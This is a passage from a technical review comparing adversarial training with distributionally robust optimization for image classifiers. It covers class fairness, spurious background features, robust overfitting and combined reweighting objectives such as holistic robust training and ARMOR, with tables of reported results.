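Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, trained the same image network on CIFAR-10 with ERM and with PGD, using a max-norm budget of 8/255. On unaltered images, the adversarially trained network classified 93% of automobiles and 65% of cats correctly. Under attack, its accuracy was 67% on automobiles and 17% on cats. CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in each class, so rarity cannot explain the difference.

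The table gives the error rates for the two hardest and the two easiest classes, from a set of runs with slightly different figures.

| Error | Cat | Dog | Car | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images, ERM | 11.3% | 10.0% | 1.8% | 3.5% |
| Unaltered images, adversarial training | 34.8% | 26.9% | 6.1% | 6.4% |
| Under attack, ERM | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Under attack, adversarial training | 82.7% | 66.4% | 34.3% | 40.8% |

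*Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning* (2024) reports a similar divergence for a larger network under AutoAttack, and adds that the problem is absent without adversarial training. Under attack, however, the ERM network's error is equal across classes only because it misclassifies every image. On unaltered images, cats had about six times the error rate of cars under ERM. The ratio was about the same after adversarial training, but the gap grew from 9.5 to 28.7 percentage points.

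The gap in percentage points matters if the mix of test images changes. If cats made up half of the images instead of a tenth, the ERM network's error would rise from about 7% to 9%, and the adversarially trained network's from about 16% to 24%. Adversarial training made this network more sensitive to a shift toward its hardest class.

Xu and colleagues ask whether the larger gap is only a side effect of lower average accuracy. They study two classes with normally distributed features, one more spread out and therefore harder to classify. They prove that adversarial training moves the best linear boundary toward the harder class, which raises that class's ordinary error and lowers the other's.

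An example with a single feature shows the effect. Let the easy class have mean −2 and standard deviation 1, and the hard class mean 2 and standard deviation 2. The threshold with the fewest ordinary errors is about −0.34, where the easy class has an error of 4.8% and the hard class 12.1%. An attacker with a budget of 1 can move every example one unit toward the other class, so the training problem is the same as if the means were −1 and 1. The best threshold is then about 0.24. On unaltered data, this threshold gives the easy class an error of 1.3% and the hard class 18.9%, while the average rises only from 8.5% to 10.1%. The threshold moves away from the easy class because that class's examples lie close together, so a threshold closer to them would cause many errors.

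On CIFAR-10, accuracy on unaltered images fell for all four classes in the table, so a general loss of accuracy also contributes there. Xu and colleagues saw similar results with another architecture, with photographs of house numbers, and with $\ell_2$ attacks, which limit the Euclidean length of the change. One response is to give the weaker classes more weight during adversarial training.

### Why an attack can make the background more useful

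Groups such as waterbirds on land differ from classes because the classifier's errors on these groups come from relying on the background. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, studied how adversarial training affects this reliance. They call a feature core if it determines the target, and spurious if it only correlates with the target through the core features. In a bird photograph, the bird is core and the background is spurious.

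They analyze a linear regression with normally distributed inputs. The target is a weighted sum of the core features plus noise, and the model predicts $\theta\cdot x$. An attacker who changes the input by $\delta$ changes the prediction by $\theta\cdot\delta$. If the attack norm is $\ell_p$, the largest possible change is $\epsilon\|\theta\|_q$, where $1/p+1/q=1$. The attacker pushes the prediction away from the target, so the worst squared error on one example is $(|y-\theta\cdot x|+\epsilon\|\theta\|_q)^2$. Let $\sigma_\theta^2$ be the ordinary mean squared error. A normal variable with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma_\theta$ has an average absolute value of $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,\sigma_\theta$, so the average worst-case loss is

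$$\sigma_\theta^2+2\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\epsilon\,\|\theta\|_q\,\sigma_\theta+\epsilon^2\|\theta\|_q^2.$$

The attack norm therefore determines how the objective penalizes the weights. With an $\ell_2$ attack, the objective penalizes their Euclidean length. With an $\ell_1$ attack, which limits the sum of the absolute changes, it penalizes only the largest absolute weight. With a max-norm attack, it penalizes the sum of the absolute weights.

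Suppose a core feature and a spurious feature each have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The target equals the core feature plus noise with standard deviation 0.1. The table compares a model that puts a weight of 1 on the core feature with a model that puts a weight of 0.5 on each feature. The attack budget is 0.5.

| Attack | Core feature only | Half on each feature |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 0.06 |
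| $\ell_1$ | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| $\ell_2$ | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Max norm | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| Max norm, spurious feature three times as large | 0.34 | 0.30 |

Without an attack, the model that uses only the core feature is better. Under an $\ell_1$ or $\ell_2$ attack, spreading the weight across both features helps because the attacker has to divide the budget between them. A max-norm attacker can change both features by the full budget, so spreading the weight doesn't help in this way. The last row rescales the spurious feature and cuts its weight to a third, which leaves the predictions unchanged. The attacker's fixed budget then does less damage through this feature, and the model that uses both features is again better.

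If the spurious feature becomes independent of the core feature, the ordinary error of the model that uses both rises from 0.06 to 0.51, while that of the core-only model stays at 0.01.

Moayeri and colleagues computed the best weights for a model with two core and three spurious features. The share of squared weight on the spurious features grew with the attack budget under $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks. Under max-norm attacks, it grew only when they scaled up the spurious features. When they broke the spurious correlations at test time, the model that used all the features was consistently more vulnerable than one restricted to core features.

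Their model assumes that core and spurious features occupy separate parts of the input. They acknowledge that the two can be entangled in practice, as when the color of an image is the spurious feature. The analysis also leaves out the effects of a finite training set, because it concerns the expected loss.

### Adversarially trained networks on new backgrounds

Moayeri and colleagues tested the theory on 20 ResNets that another team had adversarially trained on ImageNet. Half were trained against $\ell_2$ attacks, with budgets from 0.25 to 5, and half against max-norm attacks, with budgets from 0.5/255 to 8/255. The baselines were ERM networks with the same two architectures.

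One test used ImageNet-9, which sorts part of ImageNet into nine broad classes and pastes the objects onto backgrounds from other images, either of the same class or of a random class. The drop in accuracy from same-class to random-class backgrounds measures reliance on the background. The other test used Waterbirds and measured the drop in accuracy from birds on their usual background to birds on the opposite one.

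| Networks with a larger drop than the ERM baseline | ImageNet-9 | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Trained against $\ell_2$ attacks | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Trained against max-norm attacks | 5 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

On ImageNet-9, the ResNet50 trained with the largest $\ell_2$ budget lost 18.9% of its accuracy when the backgrounds became random, compared with 9.7% for the ERM network. The results fit the theory fairly well, though the effect was clear for $\ell_2$ training and mixed for max-norm training. In some tests on wider networks, max-norm training seemed to reduce reliance on backgrounds, which the theory does not explain.

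Moayeri and colleagues took features learned through adversarial training on ImageNet, kept them fixed, and trained only the last layer on Waterbirds, without attacks. Their result therefore doesn't show how a network would do after adversarial training on Waterbirds itself.

Moayeri and colleagues also used two datasets with less artificial changes. ImageNet-C adds noise, blur and similar corruptions to ImageNet photographs, which leaves the link between object and background intact. For ObjectNet, workers photographed household objects in their own homes, with unusual backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. Adversarial training lowers accuracy on ImageNet. At the largest max-norm budget, it lowered ResNet50's accuracy from 75.8% to 54.5%. To account for this, the researchers divided each network's accuracy on the new data by its ImageNet accuracy. This ratio was roughly the same for all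 networks on ImageNet-C, but was lower for the adversarially trained ones on ObjectNet.

They attribute the lower ratio to reliance on spurious features. That is plausible given the tests with pasted backgrounds, but ObjectNet also changes viewpoint and rotation, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the background. Dividing by ImageNet accuracy is also a rough correction, since a less accurate network may lose a larger fraction of its accuracy on hard images regardless of how it was trained. A fairer comparison would use networks with equal ImageNet accuracy. The ordinary ResNet18 (69.8%) and the ResNet50 trained with an $\ell_2$ budget of 1 (70.4%) come close, although they differ in size.

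Relying on a spurious feature can even raise robust accuracy. Moayeri and colleagues tinted CIFAR-10 images so that five classes were usually slightly red and the other five slightly green, then trained networks with ERM. On test images tinted the same way, a stronger link between tint and class raised accuracy without an attack, and raised it more under attack. A developer who measures robust accuracy only on data with the usual backgrounds could therefore choose a network that does worse when the backgrounds change.

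### When perturbations help small groups

*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) looks for conditions under which perturbations improve accuracy across groups. In its model, a core attribute always matches the label and a spurious one matches it with probability $\zeta$. Each attribute produces a normally distributed feature. A feature is more separable if the means for its two attribute values are further apart relative to the spread.

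When both features have variance 1 and means of 1 or −1, a linear classifier that uses only the core feature is right 84% of the time in every group. If it gives the spurious feature half as much weight as the core feature, its accuracy rises to 91% where the spurious attribute matches the label and falls to 67% where it does not. With $\zeta=0.95$, adding the spurious feature raises average accuracy over the training distribution from 84% to about 90%, but lowers it to 79% on a test set with equal groups.

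Adversarial training is hard to analyze because the perturbations change with the classifier at every step. Wang, Pan and Wang replace it with a two-stage procedure. They first find the best linear classifier for unaltered data, then perturb the training data once against that classifier and find the best classifier for the perturbed data. They measure mean accuracy across groups, weighting each group equally.

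Both $\ell_2$ and max-norm perturbations lowered this mean when the correlation was strong and the spurious feature was more separable than the core feature. Max-norm perturbations raised it when the correlation was strong but the core feature was more separable, and also when the correlation was moderate, over a broad range of separabilities.

A least-squares classifier, which is simpler than theirs, suggests where these conditions come from. It weights each feature by the feature's average agreement with the label, divided by its variance within a class. If the core feature has mean $\mu_1$ for the positive label, its agreement is $\mu_1$. For a spurious feature with mean $\mu_2$ it is $(2\zeta-1)\mu_2$, because mismatches cancel part of the signal. A max-norm perturbation lowers both agreements by the same amount $\epsilon$, so the feature with the smaller agreement loses the larger fraction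 of its weight. With $\epsilon=0.1$:

| $\mu_1$ | $\mu_2$ | $\zeta$ | Core agreement | Spurious agreement | Relative weight on the spurious feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.60 | 1.0 → 0.9 | 0.4 → 0.3 | falls |
| 1 | 2 | 0.95 | 1.0 → 0.9 | 1.8 → 1.7 | rises |
| 2 | 1 | 0.95 | 2.0 → 1.9 | 0.9 → 0.8 | falls |

An $\ell_2$ attacker instead changes each feature in proportion to its weight, so each feature loses a fraction of its agreement that is inversely proportional to its variance within a class. The spurious feature varies more within a class because it sometimes has the wrong sign, so it loses the smaller fraction and its relative weight rises.

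In experiments on synthetic data with two features, the results of the two-stage procedure matched the theory, and training with fresh perturbations at every step gave similar patterns. All the classifiers were linear, and the main calculations used a very small budget of 0.01. Wang, Pan and Wang note that separability is hard to measure in real data, so a developer cannot easily tell in advance whether max-norm training will help or hurt a particular group. An improvement in the mean over groups would also not guarantee an improvement in the worst group.

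### Reweighted classifiers under attack

Experiments that test chi-square and other f-divergence training against adversarial attacks are fewer and weaker. The most direct numbers come from *Nested Stochastic Algorithm for Generalized Sinkhorn distance-Regularized Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025), which compares a new method with ERM and with chi-square training that uses a fixed penalty. Some of the classifiers were logistic regression models trained on 250 features that a pretrained network extracted from CIFAR-10 images, and the attacks changed those features. The others were LeNet models trained on MNIST images. The momentum attack in the table is a variant of PGD.

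| Classifier and attack | Budget | Accuracy, ERM | Accuracy, chi-square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, none | 0 | 70.8% | 77.6% |
| Logistic, one-step | 0.02 | 52.3% | 63.4% |
| Logistic, max-norm PGD | 0.35 | 9.5% | 27.0% |
| LeNet, none | 0 | 96.2% | 95.2% |
| LeNet, one-step | 0.30 | 73.0% | 55.4% |
| LeNet, max-norm PGD | 0.35 | 54.6% | 79.5% |
| LeNet, momentum | 0.40 | 16.3% | 50.6% |

In these tests, chi-square training gives substantial protection against most of the attacks but makes LeNet more vulnerable to the one-step attack. The experimenters computed the altered inputs from each model before training it, so that every method would face the same test inputs. This means the attacks were not aimed at the trained classifiers. An untrained network's gradient is a poor guide to where a trained one is weak, and changes that aren't aimed at a classifier's weaknesses do much less damage,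 as in the earlier comparison with random noise.

Some of the results look like those of a poorly aimed attack. Raising the max-norm budget for PGD on LeNet from 0.05 to 0.35 lowered ERM accuracy only from 57.5% to 54.6%. Under $\ell_2$ PGD, which the paper calls ineffective, accuracy barely changed for any method as the budget quadrupled.

Different learning rates may also confound the logistic comparison. The chi-square and ERM classifiers began from the same random weights, but chi-square trained with a learning rate of 0.08 and ERM with 0.03. An attack computed from the starting weights exploits whatever part of them remains after training, so a classifier that has moved further from them could resist the attack better for reasons unrelated to reweighting. ERM was also almost 7 points less accurate before any attack, which suggests that its training had not gone as far.

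For LeNet, the learning rates were the same. With the penalty of 0.5 listed for that experiment, an example's weight is 1 plus its loss minus the average loss, as long as no weight reaches zero. An example whose loss is 0.1 above average has a weight of 1.1. At an accuracy of about 95%, most examples would have weights close to 1, so a consistent difference of 25 points under attack is surprising. Repeated training runs would show how much of the difference is due to chance.

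*Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2021) includes a related test of Kullback-Leibler DRO. The experimenters trained linear classifiers on pretrained ResNet-18 features from four image datasets, then applied $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ PGD attacks and random noise. Errors rose with perturbation size for every method, but more slowly for the paper's own method, whose opponent can move inputs, than for ERM or Kullback-Leibler reweighting. The comparison also included Wasserstein DRO, the closest relative of adversarial training, but the experimenters could solve that problem only with a heuristic, which they say did not produce satisfactory classifiers. The experiment therefore doesn't show how reweighting compares with well-executed adversarial training.

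*Like Oil and Water* (2025) finds that group robustness methods amplify poisoned training examples. This fits the tendency of reweighting to favor high-loss examples. However, poisoning the training data is a separate threat from altering test inputs, and the finding does not measure resistance to the latter.

### What a convincing attack would require

A low error under a weak attack is poor evidence of robustness. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), which introduced AutoAttack, retested 49 models from published defenses. In all but one case, robust accuracy was lower under AutoAttack than the original paper had reported. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for 8 of them. Those defenses had at least been tested against attacks that their developers considered serious, so results from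 attacks on a model that was not adversarially trained deserve even more caution.

Testing every method on the same altered images can also bias a comparison. In one set of tests, *Adversarially Robust Kernel Smoothing* (2021) computed PGD attacks on the ERM model and used the resulting images to test every model. ERM was the least robust, but this design puts it at some disadvantage because the attacks were computed against it alone. The paper also reports white-box attacks, in which each model is tested on perturbations computed from its own gradients. It cautions against ranking PGD training below DRO on the basis of such tests, because the result depends on the chosen uncertainty sets.

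Reweighting training examples can change which attacks succeed. *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that an earlier method that adds example weights to adversarial training improved accuracy under PGD but left classifiers vulnerable to other attacks. A test of reweighted classifiers should therefore use several attacks. It should also count errors instead of comparing losses, because reweighting can lower the worst-case loss without changing any predicted labels.

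Reweighting probably gives little protection against adversarial attacks when a very wide network fits its training data closely. Zhai and colleagues proved that such a network makes nearly the same predictions with reweighting as with ERM, and Xu and colleagues' ERM network misclassified every CIFAR-10 image under PGD at 8/255. Strong regularization or early stopping can make the reweighted and ERM networks differ, but how much this would change robust accuracy is an open question.

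### The missing experiment

None of the studies described here trains classifiers with both methods on the same data and runs both tests on each, though such a study may exist elsewhere. Adversarial training did not transfer to the other test in several cases, where direct measurements of accuracy on classes and backgrounds found larger gaps. Whether reweighting transfers is unclear, mostly because it has not been measured well. Weak attacks have produced mixed results, and there is no reliable measurement of robust accuracy for a chi-square, CVaR or group DRO network under a white-box attack.

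The wording of papers can hide this gap. When Sagawa and colleagues report a "robust accuracy" of 78.9% for group DRO on CelebA with 64 imprecisely chosen groups, they mean the accuracy on the worst of the four original groups, measured on images that had not been adversarially attacked.

A matched experiment could use Waterbirds and CelebA, where the groups are known. Every method would start from the same pretrained ResNet50 and use the same training images and the same number of hyperparameter settings. The methods should include ERM, equal weight per group, chi-square DRO, CVaR, group DRO, and adversarial training against $\ell_2$ and max-norm attacks. No conversion exists between a chi-square radius and a perturbation budget, so the experimenters would have to train at several values of each and compare the resulting curves.

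A test of both methods would measure each classifier's accuracy on unaltered images, worst-group accuracy, robust accuracy, and robust accuracy in the worst group. The last measure matters because an attack may hurt some groups more than others. In *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026), as the budget of a one-step attack on an ERM logistic classifier rose from 0.1 to 0.3, the classifier's balanced accuracy fell from 73.1% to 64.1%, and the gap between groups in the rate of positive predictions widened from 20.1 to 23.9 points.

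The outcome could depend on which model the experimenters keep from each training run. Sagawa and colleagues stopped training when worst-group accuracy on validation data was highest, which favors that measure. A developer interested in attacks would stop when validation robust accuracy was highest, and might end up with a different network. The experimenters should apply both rules to every method and use separate test data for the final figures. They should also train networks without adversaries to the same clean accuracy as the adversarially trained ones. Otherwise, a lower worst-group accuracy after adversarial training may only reflect a generally weaker classifier.

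The attacks would have to be white-box, using AutoAttack and PGD with several restarts, and the budgets should increase until even the best network fails. If the chi-square network lost its accuracy at the same small budgets as the ERM network, this would show that reweighting does not transfer to altered inputs in this setting. If it stayed accurate at larger budgets than the ERM network, with equal clean accuracy, the gains in the LeNet experiment would be worth re-examining.

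## Training objectives that reweight and perturb at once

A developer who needs protection against both a changed mix of cases and altered inputs can train against a single adversary that reweights the training examples and perturbs their inputs. Most of the methods below were proposed for the narrower purpose of making adversarial training work better on new data. It is often hard to tell from the published comparisons how much of their benefit comes from the weights.

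### Perturb, then reweight

Let $\ell_i^\epsilon$ be the loss on the worst version of example $i$ within the perturbation budget. The two-step objective replaces each loss in f-divergence DRO with this perturbed loss:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{r}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n r_i\,\ell_i^\epsilon,\qquad \ell_i^\epsilon=\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ell(\theta;x_i+\delta,y_i),$$

with the same constraints on the weights as before. For the chi-square and Kullback-Leibler divergences, a radius of zero forces every weight to equal 1, which leaves adversarial training. A budget of zero makes $\ell_i^\epsilon$ the ordinary loss, which leaves f-divergence DRO.

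The weights now depend on both how badly the classifier does on an example before the attack and how vulnerable the example is to the attack. The table uses the four earlier losses, made-up perturbed losses, and a chi-square radius of 0.25.

| | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 | Example 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| Weight without perturbation | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 1.86 |
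| Perturbed loss | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Weight after perturbation | 0.39 | 1.29 | 0.66 | 1.65 |

Example 2 looks easy until the attack, so reweighting alone would reduce its influence, whereas the two-step objective increases it.

When each input has its own perturbation limit, the opponent gains nothing by reweighting first and perturbing second, because the worst version of an input doesn't depend on its weight. *Certified Robust Neural Networks* (Bennouna, Lucas and Van Parys, 2023) proves this for the divergence it uses. The order can matter when all inputs share one limit on total movement, because moving a heavily weighted example after reweighting uses up more of that limit.

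Hu and colleagues' Theorem 1 applies to this objective too. If the perturbed loss is 1 when some permitted version of the input gets a wrong label and 0 otherwise, the worst-case reweighted loss depends only on the average perturbed loss, which is the classifier's error under attack. Below saturation, the two-step objective therefore ranks classifiers in the same order as that error. Weighting individual examples can reduce the error only by correcting for the surrogate loss, the limited training data or the optimizer.

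### Robust overfitting

The main argument for adding weights is that adversarial training overfits when data is limited. In ordinary training of large networks, test accuracy usually doesn't fall even if training continues long after the network fits its examples. Rice, Wong and Kolter showed in 2020 that in adversarial training, robust test accuracy does start to fall, usually soon after the first cut in the learning rate, while the robust training loss keeps improving. This is called robust overfitting.

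Bennouna and colleagues repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. Robust accuracy under PGD training peaked at 53.2% and ended at 46.1% after 200 epochs. The test loss rose more sharply than the error rate, which they take as a sign that the network was growing more confident in its mistakes. Early stopping gave a robust accuracy of 53.1%.

They also offer a theoretical explanation. Take two independent training sets and the classifier that adversarial training produces from each. Now attack the second set twice, once against the first classifier and once against the second, and measure the first classifier's loss on both versions. Its loss is at least as high on the version aimed at it. The average difference, which they call the adversary shift, measures how much a classifier has adapted to the particular perturbations it saw in training. They prove that

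$$\text{gap of adversarial training}=\text{gap of ERM on the perturbed data}+\text{adversary shift},$$

where each gap is the expected test loss minus the expected training loss.

The proof assumes that the trained classifier would be optimal on its final perturbed inputs if those were held fixed. This holds for convex losses but not necessarily for neural networks. The theorem compares adversarial training with ERM on perturbed data, so it does not prove that adversarial training overfits more than ERM on the original images, although Bennouna and colleagues present it as evidence for that.

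A divergence ball is a natural remedy for errors that arise because the training set is only a sample, since a small ball also protects against sampling error in ordinary training.

### Holistic robust training

Bennouna and colleagues build this idea into holistic robust training, whose uncertainty set has three parameters. Starting from the training distribution $P$, the opponent may move each example within the budget $\epsilon$, and may replace a share $\kappa$ of the examples with anything at all. This gives an intermediate distribution $P'$. The opponent then chooses any $Q$ with

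$$\mathrm{KL}(P'\,\|\,Q)=\mathbb{E}_{P'}\!\left[\log\frac{dP'}{dQ}\right]\le\rho.$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence here runs in the opposite direction from the one used earlier, and corresponds to $f(t)=-\log t$. If the opponent only reweights the existing examples, the weights have the form

$$r_i=\frac{a}{\eta-\ell_i^\epsilon},$$

where $\eta$ lies above every loss and $a$ makes the weights average 1. No example loses all its weight. For losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 1.4 and a radius of 0.1, the weights are about 0.68, 0.71, 0.75 and 1.86, close to those for a chi-square radius of 0.25. The reversed divergence also lets $Q$ put some probability on inputs that the training set lacks, so the exact objective includes the highest loss that any possible input could have. In practice, the algorithm uses the highest perturbed loss in the current batch instead.

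In each training step, PGD alters the images in a batch, a convex solver finds the worst-case weights for their losses, and a gradient step on the weighted loss updates the network. The solver's computation depends on the batch size but not on the network. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, an epoch took 2.75 minutes, compared with 2.60 for PGD training.

The share $\kappa$ is meant to protect against poisoned training data. The opponent moves probability from the examples with the lowest losses to the worst possible input, to raise the expected loss as much as possible. This is nearly the reverse of *DORO*, which discards the examples with the highest losses. In one test, Bennouna and colleagues trained on a quarter of CIFAR-10 with 10% of the labels flipped. Using only this part of the method still gave a lower error on clean test images than ERM (25.3% versus 28.8%).

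#### What the certificate requires

The guarantee says that the training objective is, with high probability, an upper bound on the expected test loss under attack. Suppose that the training budget exceeds the attacker's budget by a margin $\delta$, and that $\kappa$ exceeds the poisoned share by at least $\delta$. The bound then holds for all classifiers at once with probability at least

$$1-\Big(\frac4\delta\Big)^{m}e^{-\rho n},$$

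where $m$ is the number of balls of radius $\delta$ needed to cover all possible labeled inputs. It does not depend on the number of parameters in the network.

For images, however, $m$ is enormous. With 50,000 training images and a radius of 0.1, the formula gives a positive probability only if fewer than about 3,600 balls cover the whole space, even for the largest possible $\delta$. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove a similar bound in *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* and suggest that $m$ is manageable because CIFAR-10 images vary along only about 26 dimensions. But ten balls per dimension would already require $10^{26}$ balls. The theorem also requires $\kappa>0$, whereas the robust overfitting experiment sets $\kappa=0$. The case for the method on image data therefore rests on experiments, including one in which the training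 loss usually exceeded the test loss under attack.

#### Results with and without the weights

Holistic robust training with $\rho=0$ and $\kappa=0$ is PGD training, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the weights. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the best point in training and after 200 epochs. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that adds a penalty to the ordinary loss when the predictions for an image and its altered version differ.

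| Training | Best | Final |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 53.2% | 46.1% |
| PGD with early stopping | 53.3% | 53.1% |
| TRADES | 51.2% | 48.0% |
| Holistic robust, $\kappa=0$ | 52.2% | 50.4% |

The weights reduced the drop in accuracy late in training from about 7 points to 2, but they also lowered peak accuracy by a point, and PGD with early stopping finished with accuracy 2.7 points higher. Bennouna and colleagues respond that PGD's accuracy changes steeply around its peak, so early stopping may be unreliable on smaller practical datasets.

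Another of their experiments provides evidence on whether reweighting alone protects against altered inputs. After tuning each method on validation data, they attacked CIFAR-10 networks with ten steps of PGD and an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.1.

| Training | Error, unaltered images | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 9.4% | 35.4% |
| Kullback-Leibler DRO | 9.0% | 38.1% |
| PGD | 10.6% | 20.2% |
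| Holistic robust | 9.0% | 18.5% |

Reweighting without perturbation gave no protection here. The attack is fairly weak, but a stronger one would be unlikely to show more robustness. Adding reweighting to perturbation lowered the error under attack by another 1.7 points. Part of that gain may come from tuning, because holistic robust training has more settings than PGD training, which it includes as a special case.

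### Adding weights to Wasserstein training

Liu and colleagues found that adversarial training with a Wasserstein budget also overfits. Their method, statistically robust Wasserstein DRO, uses the uncertainty set

$$\mathcal U=\big\{Q:\ \text{some } P' \text{ has } W_p(P,P')\le\epsilon \text{ and } \mathrm{KL}(P'\,\|\,Q)\le\rho\big\}.$$

The opponent moves the inputs within a shared budget and then reweights them. There is no separate allowance for poisoned data.

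Solving the problem exactly is too hard when the model is a neural network, so the algorithm approximates it. It finds altered images with UDR, a 2022 method that lets an image move beyond the usual limit, subject to a penalty $\lambda$. Each search step follows the sign of the input gradient and then pulls the image back toward its original in proportion to $\lambda$. After each batch, the algorithm raises $\lambda$ if the average distance exceeded $\epsilon$ and lowers it if the distance was smaller. A solver then computes the weights for the batch, as in holistic robust training. An epoch takes less than 1% longer than with UDR alone.

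The table shows their robust accuracies at a budget of 8/255, averaged over three runs. The wide-network results are for a WideResNet, and the others are for a ResNet-18. The attack is PGD with ten steps, except in the AutoAttack column.

| Training | CIFAR-10, best → final | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, best → final | CIFAR-10, wide network, best → final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 52.9% → 45.2% | 41.6% | 29.4% → 21.9% | 55.6% → 48.8% |
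| UDR | 53.2% → 46.6% | 42.8% | 29.4% → 22.1% | 55.8% → 49.0% |
| Holistic robust | 51.2% → 47.3% | 42.0% | 28.4% → 21.2% | 52.5% → 48.5% |
| Statistically robust | 52.0% → 48.6% | 44.1% | 29.0% → 23.1% | 53.9% → 51.3% |

UDR is the closest version of the new method without weights. Adding weights raised CIFAR-10 accuracy at the end of training by 2.0 points but lowered accuracy at the best checkpoint by 1.3. The pattern was the same on CIFAR-100 and for the wide network. Under AutoAttack, which Liu and colleagues apparently ran on the final networks, the gain was 1.3 points. The weights thus make late training less harmful, but in these tests a developer who could identify the best checkpoint would have done better without them.

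These results are less favorable to holistic robust training than those in the original paper. Its final accuracy was slightly below that of PGD training on CIFAR-100 and with the wide network. On CIFAR-10 with the ResNet-18, it beat PGD training by 2.2 points under the PGD attack but by only 0.4 under AutoAttack, so an evaluation with PGD alone would have overstated the benefit.

A larger radius reduces overfitting further but lowers accuracy on unaltered images, which fell from 84.8% with no reweighting to 80.4% at a radius of 0.2. Training with a larger perturbation budget can also trade this accuracy for robustness. When Liu and colleagues trained with PGD at 12/255 and tested at 8/255, final accuracy was 44.5% under AutoAttack and 79.6% on unaltered images. Their reweighting method, trained at 8/255, reached about the same accuracy under AutoAttack and 83.3% on unaltered images.

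### One budget for moving and reweighting

The methods so far set separate limits on perturbation and reweighting. Birrell and Ebrahimi (2025), in *Optimal Transport Regularized Divergences*, give the opponent one budget for both. Let $C(P',Q)$ be the lowest cost of moving probability to turn $P'$ into $Q$. Their divergence is

$$D^c(Q\,\|\,P)=\inf_{P'}\big\{D(P'\,\|\,P)+C(P',Q)\big\}.$$

Birrell and Ebrahimi's ARMOR training methods use a divergence that combines reweighting with movement of the inputs. The opponent first reweights $P$ into $P'$ and then moves the inputs, with a penalty for each step. The divergence is the smallest total penalty for reaching a given distribution. When the penalty for movement is very large relative to the penalty for reweighting, the method approaches f-divergence DRO, and when it is very small, the method approaches Wasserstein-type training after suitable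 rescaling.

For the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the dual combines two earlier formulas. The penalized loss $\phi_\lambda$ of Sinha and colleagues, with a price of $\lambda$ per unit of movement cost, takes the place of the ordinary loss in the Kullback-Leibler objective. With a total budget of $\tau$, the robust risk is

$$\inf_{\lambda>0}\Big\{\lambda\tau+\lambda\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{\phi_\lambda(x_i,y_i)/\lambda}\Big)\Big\}.$$

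Each altered example has a weight proportional to $e^{\phi_\lambda/\lambda}$. The same $\lambda$ sets both the penalty for moving an example and how unequal the weights become. Birrell and Ebrahimi also use a family of divergences that includes half the chi-square divergence. With these divergences, an example gets zero weight if its $\phi_\lambda$ is below a cutoff that changes during training.

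The reported gains of ARMOR-TRADES over UDR-TRADES against AutoAttack are up to 1.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.1 points on CIFAR-100. The perturbation budgets were 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.01 (about 2.6/255) for CIFAR-100.

| Training | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, unaltered | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UDR | 81.7% | 48.4% | 73.5% | 41.9% |
| ARMOR-UDR | 80.3% | 48.6% | 70.5% | 43.8% |
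| TRADES | 80.8% | 49.1% | 68.1% | 46.7% |
| UDR-TRADES | 84.4% | 49.9% | 69.6% | 47.8% |
| ARMOR-TRADES | 80.8% | 51.8% | 67.1% | 49.9% |

These headline comparisons do not isolate the effect of the weights, because UDR-TRADES lets images move beyond the usual limit with a penalty, while ARMOR-TRADES keeps the hard limit of plain TRADES. Plain TRADES is therefore the closer baseline, and the gains over it are 2.7 and 3.2 points, with little or no loss on unaltered images. But Birrell and Ebrahimi copied the TRADES figures from the UDR paper rather than running the method themselves, so differences in training could account for part of the gap. UDR reached 48.4% under AutoAttack in their experiments and 42.8% in those of Liu and colleagues, with the same type of network and budget.

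They did run the UDR baseline themselves. Compared with it, ARMOR-UDR gained only 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.9 on CIFAR-100, while its accuracy on unaltered images was 1.4 and 3.0 points lower.

Their most direct ablation gradually raises the minimum weight of every example until all weights are equal. Performance on MNIST fell markedly, both with and without an attack. This supports the view that the weights matter, but they report no such test on the CIFAR datasets, which are much harder than MNIST.

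Birrell and Shen (March 2026) supplied the missing statistical theory in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*. They prove that the lowest robust risk on the training set is close to the lowest in the population, except with a probability that shrinks exponentially in $n$. A classifier that solves the training problem also approximately solves the population problem. Their bound prevents the training objective from being too high or too low, whereas the certificates above only prevent it from being too low.

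The theorem requires a bounded loss that cannot change too quickly with the input, and the allowed gap includes terms for the complexity of the set of classifiers. The probability of failure includes a term for each class to account for the chance that the sample contains too few of its examples. With ten equally common classes and 50,000 images, these terms are negligible, so for large networks the complexity terms are more likely to determine whether the bound is useful. The theory shows that training on a sample can approximate the intended objective, but not that adding weights to the objective improves robust accuracy.

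### Weights on perturbations instead of examples

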